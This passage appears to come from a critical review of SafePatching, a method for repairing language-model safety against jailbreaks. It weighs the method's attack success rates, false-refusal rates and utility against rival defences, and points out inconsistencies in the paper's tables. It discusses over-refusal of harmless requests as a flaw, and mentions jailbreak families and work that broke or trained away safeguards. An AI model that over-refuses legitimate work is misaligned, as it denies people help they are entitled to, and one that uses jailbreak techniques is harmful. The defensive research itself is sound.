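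A method from the same university as SafePatching suggests that selecting weights can help when the selection uses more information. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced the method, IRR, in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* to repair models that have lost safety through fine-tuning. It starts from a safety vector, the difference between an aligned model and an unsafe copy. IRR removes a fine-tuning change if it pushes a weight in the opposite direction from this vector and the weight is also important for refusing harmful questions. It then adjusts the remaining changes to limit the damage to the customer's task.

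On a Llama 2 model fine-tuned for programming, IRR raised the average safety score from 69.99 to 98.96, while the programming score fell only from 19.02 to 18.96. RESTA reached nearly the same safety but cut the programming score to 14.88. DARE's random thinning alone left safety almost unchanged, at 70.16. Wu and colleagues also tried removing changes at random, and removing them by importance without checking their direction. Both versions lost much more task performance for the same gain in safety.

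SafePatching selects entries by importance and doesn't check their direction. If the two patches' entries for a weight both rank highly, it treats them as a conflict even when they push the weight the same way. It leaves entries that push in opposite directions to the random draw if they fall below the top few percent.

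## What the tests found and how far they can be trusted

In the second version of the SafePatching paper, the Harbin team measures the safety of its four backbones with 100 "seen" and 50 "unseen" prompts from each of the four jailbreak methods. It measures false refusals with 250 harmless requests from XSTest and 300 from OKTest. To measure utility, it uses seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades the model's replies in short conversations.

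### Seen and unseen jailbreaks

On Llama 2, SafePatching cut the attack success rate by about two thirds, from 24% to 7.25% on seen prompts and from 21% to 7.50% on unseen ones. The patched model resisted unseen prompts about as well as seen ones. Gemma and Mistral did much worse on unseen prompts.

| Model | Seen prompts (400) | Unseen prompts (200) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, unmodified | 24% (96) | 21% (42) |
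| Llama 2 with SafePatching | 7.25% (29) | 7.50% (15) |
| Gemma with SafePatching | 1.75% (7) | 15% (30) |
| Mistral with SafePatching | 6.75% (27) | 15.50% (31) |

*Attack success rates in the second version, with the number of successful prompts in brackets.*

With 200 prompts, a measured rate of 15% could reflect a true rate of roughly 10% to 20%, so chance can't explain the gap for Gemma or Mistral. The unseen prompts may have been harder for these two models to begin with. If not, the models partly learned to resist particular prompts. The unseen column matters more to a developer repairing a model after an attack, because attackers can easily reword a prompt.

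It isn't clear what "seen" means. The training set contains only jailbreaks that worked, yet unmodified Llama 2 resisted 76% of the seen prompts, so those prompts can't all come from it. Perhaps they use the same harmful questions as the training set but different jailbreaks.

Both groups of prompts also come from the same four methods, so the test doesn't show how a patched model would handle prompts from a fifth. A defence can do well on average and still do badly against one kind of attack. *AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested several defences on Llama 3.1 against seven kinds of attack. One defence, called Surgical, blocked about 76% of attacks on average, including every role-playing attack but only 10% of those written in cipher.

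### How many false refusals remain

The second version gives two different false refusal rates on XSTest for Llama 2 with SafePatching, 3.33% in one table and 7.60% in another. The unmodified model's rate is 8%, or 20 of 250 prompts. SafePatching removed more than half of the false refusals if the 3.33% figure is right, but only one, from 20 to 19, if the 7.60% figure is right.

A single run on XSTest's 250 prompts can only produce multiples of 0.4%, and 3.33% isn't one of them. But it does match 10 of the 300 prompts in OKTest. The same is true of the 7.33% reported for task arithmetic (22 prompts) and the 10.67% reported for the safety patch alone (32 prompts). So these figures may be OKTest results under the wrong heading. They could also be averages of three runs on XSTest, but that wouldn't explain the contradiction with 7.60%. Either way, the claim that SafePatching substantially reduces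 Llama 2's false refusals on XSTest is uncertain in the second version.

The scoring adds to the doubt, because a single annotator judged the refusals and only full refusals counted. A model that lectures the user before answering gets the same score as one that simply answers. In an example from the first version, the team asked Llama 2 to list the people, organisations and places in a news story about a car factory. The unmodified model objected that "Gigafactory" was a Tesla trademark and that the question assumed the chief executives were men, then did the task. SafePatching removed the objections, but a count of full refusals would miss that improvement.

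AdaSteer's tests use a stricter measure, the share of answers that comply fully, as judged by GPT-4o. Such differences probably help explain why the Harbin team's XSTest figure for unmodified Llama 2 is so much lower than the figures from Hazra and colleagues and from the ProSafePrune tests.

A low false-refusal rate on XSTest also doesn't guarantee a low rate on other harmless requests. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Llama 3 to refuse harmful questions and measured how often it refused harmless ones from five sets. Even with their method for limiting false refusals, its refusal rate ranged from 1% on school mathematics to 59% on harmless questions designed to look harmful.

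Xue and colleagues trace refusals of harmless requests to the harmless parts of harmful training examples. For instance, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents also mentions cabinets, documents and offices. They removed the harmful intent from their training questions and gave the model the harmless questions that remained. The model refused 3.63% of these before the safety training and all of them after training on refusals alone.

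SafePatching doesn't train on refusals, so the effect may be weaker. But its second version trains on jailbreaks, which often hide a harmful request inside a harmless task such as completing code. A patched model might start refusing the harmless task too. The team could check this by removing the harmful content from its 500 training prompts and counting how many of the resulting prompts the model refuses. XSTest and OKTest would not reveal the problem because they consist of short questions with alarming words.

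### The comparison with other methods

In the second version, most of the Llama 3 figures for the rival unlearning methods are the same as the Llama 2 figures. Two different models are unlikely to give identical results on so many tests. The most likely explanation is that someone copied the numbers into the wrong table. Until the team corrects them, the Llama 3 comparison with unlearning is unusable.

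The first version, whose main safety test uses plain harmful instructions instead of jailbreaks, has a fuller set of distinct results.

| Method | Harmful answers (AdvBench) | False refusals (XSTest) | Ordinary tasks, average | Conversation (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 31.73% | 8% | 40.35 | 6.01 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.58% | 44.40% | 39.32 | 3.11 |
| Gradient ascent with random answers | 2.31% | 23.59% | 39.05 | 4.19 |
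| Subtracting a harmful weight change | 1.54% | 68% | 36.57 | 4.73 |
| Negative Preference Optimization | 26.73% | 8.79% | 39.06 | 5.79 |
| SafeDecoding | 0% | 80.80% | not tested | 5.72 |
| Self-Contrastive Decoding | 0% | 22.80% | not tested | 3.98 |
| ROSE | 0% | 43.20% | not tested | 4.14 |
| SafePatching | 3.27% | 5.60% | 39.99 | 6.16 |

*Results for Llama-2-7B-Chat in the first version of the SafePatching paper.*

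SafePatching is the only method tested that reduced both harmful answers and false refusals. Six of the seven others left fewer harmful answers but refused between 23% and 81% of the harmless questions. Most of them also made the model much worse at conversation. The average over ordinary tasks hardly shows this damage. With gradient ascent, for example, that average fell by only about one point, while the MT-Bench score fell by almost half. Many of the ordinary tasks involve picking from fixed answers, which a model can still do when its writing has become poor.

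The rival methods may not have been tuned well. The team used the settings in the rivals' original code and searched for better ones when a method fell short of the expected performance. Those settings allowed up to 1,000 steps of gradient ascent, while SafePatching's safety patch took about 43. Longer ascent makes a model refuse more and write worse, so some of the difference in results may come from the length of training. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, Negative Preference Optimization raised the share of harmful answers from 23.08% to 29.40%, so it probably did not get a fair test.

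In later work by the same group, the decoding methods also look less harmful to ordinary use. In the AdaSteer tests, ROSE lowered the average rate of full compliance with harmless requests from 94.40% to 90.45% on Llama 3.1 and raised it from 95% to 97% on Qwen 2.5. Self-Contrastive Decoding changed it by about one point on each model. These effects are much milder than those the first SafePatching paper found on Llama 2, which was unusually quick to refuse. But the general quality of the answers suffered, and both methods won less than 3% of the time when a judge compared their answers with the unmodified model's.

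### Was Llama 2 really that unsafe?

In the first version, the team found that the unmodified Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 31.73% of the plain AdvBench instructions, a surprisingly high rate. Hazra and colleagues found 19.8%, and in the ProSafePrune tests Llama 2 refused all of them. The wording around each request may explain the difference. Chat models are trained with special markers and sometimes a standing instruction at the start of a conversation, and they can refuse fewer harmful requests without them. If the Harbin team left any of these out, part of what SafePatching repaired was a fault in the test rather than in the model. The paper's examples do show the unmodified model complying with a dangerous request, so the way answers were judged can't account for the whole difference.

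In the first version, a small language model trained on human labels judges harmfulness by sorting each response into one of six categories. Only the category for following the instruction directly counts as harmful. Another category covers responses that include a disclaimer or recommend an expert, so dangerous advice with a warning attached might be counted as harmless.

In the second version, the team checked its harm classifier on 50 items. Even if the classifier had judged all 50 correctly, its true error rate could be as high as about 6%, nearly as large as the 7.25% attack success rate reported for SafePatching on Llama 2. The fall from 24% to 7.25% is too big for such errors to explain, but small differences between methods mean little, such as SafePatching's lead of one jailbreak over task arithmetic on the seen prompts.

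The first version's results on BeaverTails are also puzzling. SafePatching reduced harmful answers from 19.64% to 7.87%, while the three decoding methods are listed at 0.01% to 0.03%. The test has 1,207 questions, so even one harmful answer in three full runs would be 0.03%. The decoding figures are probably fractions, which would make them 1% to 3%. Correcting them would not change the ranking, but the discrepancy is another sign that the tables need checking.

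### Ordinary tasks and the larger model

On the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, SafePatching lowered the average for ordinary tasks by 0.36 points in the first version. The largest losses were a little over one point each, on general knowledge (MMLU) and on a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The MT-Bench score rose by 0.15 on a ten-point scale, which the team credits to fewer needless objections like the ones about the car factory. That explanation is plausible, but MT-Bench has only 80 conversations, so a gain this small could also come from chance.

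The first version also includes Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, the largest model the team has tried.

| Test | Unmodified | With SafePatching |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, AdvBench | 23.08% | 4.32% |
| Harmful answers, BeaverTails | 12.34% | 11.02% |
| False refusals, XSTest | 8.40% | 6.80% |
| False refusals, OKTest | 2.67% | 1% |
| Ordinary tasks, average | 45.78 | 44.84 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 36.54 | 32.6 |
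| Conversation (MT-Bench) | 6.47 | 6.63 |

*Results for Llama-2-13B-Chat in the first version.*

GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take several steps to solve, accounts for 60% of the drop in the average. The model's score on it fell by almost four points, or about one in nine of the problems it used to get right. Plain gradient ascent did much more harm to conversation but lowered the GSM8K score by less than half a point. So "utility preservation" holds for most of the tests but not for this one. The smaller model lost only 0.3 points, so its result did not predict this drop.

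The safety results are also uneven. Harmful answers to AdvBench fell by four fifths, but on BeaverTails they barely changed, even though the training examples came from BeaverTails. The team doesn't explain the difference.

### Patching the same model repeatedly

Developers find new problems after fixing old ones, so a useful method has to work repeatedly without later patches undoing earlier ones. The first version tests this with three rounds of patching on the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. The first round covers drugs, weapons and banned substances, the second animal abuse, and the third misinformation about ethics, law and safety. Each round trains on 1,000 harmful examples from its own category and none from the earlier ones.

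| Method | Harmful answers (BeaverTails) | False refusals (XSTest) | Conversation (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 24.76% | 8% | 6.01 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.10% | 27.07% | 2.65 |
| Gradient ascent with random answers | 3.78% | 18.53% | 3.95 |
| Negative Preference Optimization | 0% | 99.47% | 2.88 |
| SafePatching | 8.38% | 4.33% | 5.99 |

*Averages over the three rounds, from the first version.*

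The model treated with SafePatching gave harmful answers more often than those treated with the other three methods, but it was the only one that remained usable. Its conversation score hardly changed, which is encouraging because the weight changes from successive rounds could easily have accumulated and seriously damaged the model.

Averages over three rounds can't show whether the first repair survived the third, but the team also plots the individual rounds for SafePatching and one rival and concludes that the gains last. Three rounds with 100 test questions per category is still a short trial, and a developer might need dozens of rounds. The tuning problem also recurs in this test. Negative Preference Optimization barely changed the model in the main comparison, but here it made the model refuse practically everything. With settings somewhere in between, it might have been a serious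 competitor.

### What it costs

A patched model runs at its original speed because it has the same number of weights. In the team's tests, Self-Contrastive Decoding took 2.48 times as long to produce each token, and ROSE took 2.08 times as long. SafeDecoding took only 3% longer, but it requires a separately trained expert model. For a service with many users, even a little time saved on each token soon adds up to more than the time spent making the patches.

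The extra work is modest but larger than the team suggests when it describes the method as simple training on harmful data. In the first version's main experiment, training the two patches takes four passes through the data. The importance scoring that follows requires a separate gradient for every example and for both copies of the model, because the formula takes absolute values before it averages. If the scoring covers the whole training set, as the formula implies, it adds half as many gradient calculations as the training used. The developer also has to store the two extra copies and try different patch strengths.

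The unlearning methods also require extra general text and a copy of the original model in memory during training, both for the penalty that protects utility, while SafePatching needs neither. The team ran its experiments on four A100 processors, which a university laboratory could obtain.

### Attackers who try again

A jailbreak prompt that worked on the old model may fail on the patched one simply because the weights are different. Some attack methods build their prompts by trying thousands of small changes and keeping those that bring the target model closer to complying, which fits the prompts closely to that model. An attacker who repeats the search against the patched model may find a new prompt that works, so a fair test has to run the attack again.

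The Harbin team probably did not do this in the second version. It tested a fixed number of prompts for each method, which suggests it prepared them in advance. The first version reports AdvBench results "under the attack of ReNeLLM", a method that rewrites harmful requests and hides them in other tasks, but doesn't specify whether the attack started afresh on the patched model. Neither version includes an attack the team designed specifically to defeat SafePatching.

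Defences often look weaker once someone tries to break them. For example, *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) reports breaking AdaSteer by manipulating the model's internal activity.

People who can download a model can also train its safeguards away. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) examine defences meant to withstand this. They warn that such defences are extremely difficult to test, and that tests can easily make them seem more durable than they are. They recommend limiting claims to precisely defined threats. SafePatching borrows its scoring method from Boyi Wei, one of the paper's co-authors.

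This criticism doesn't apply directly, because the Harbin team doesn't claim that its patches survive further training, but the advice about narrow claims does apply. The second version's tests support a claim about prepared prompts from four known attacks on four small models, but not a general claim about resistance to jailbreaks.

In the first version, the team acknowledges that it lacked the computing power to test models above 13 billion parameters, and that it studied general safety without testing specialised fields such as medicine or law. The second version added more kinds of model but dropped the 13-billion-parameter one from its main tests, so it doesn't help show how well the method works on larger models.

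### How other researchers have received it

No one outside the team appears to have replicated SafePatching or published a review of it. No published critique seems to have raised the inconsistencies in its tables, which are visible in the numbers. Other researchers cite the paper mostly in passing. Xue and colleagues wrongly list it among methods that add harmless examples to the training data, as the ProSafePrune paper also does, and they don't test it.

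Even the group behind SafePatching has not compared it directly with their later method, AdaSteer. AdaSteer has the same first author and also aims for safety, few false refusals and utility, but Zhao and colleagues compare it only with defences that need no training. They say further safety training is expensive and its success varies greatly with the quality of the data. Including SafePatching would have been an obvious way to test that argument.
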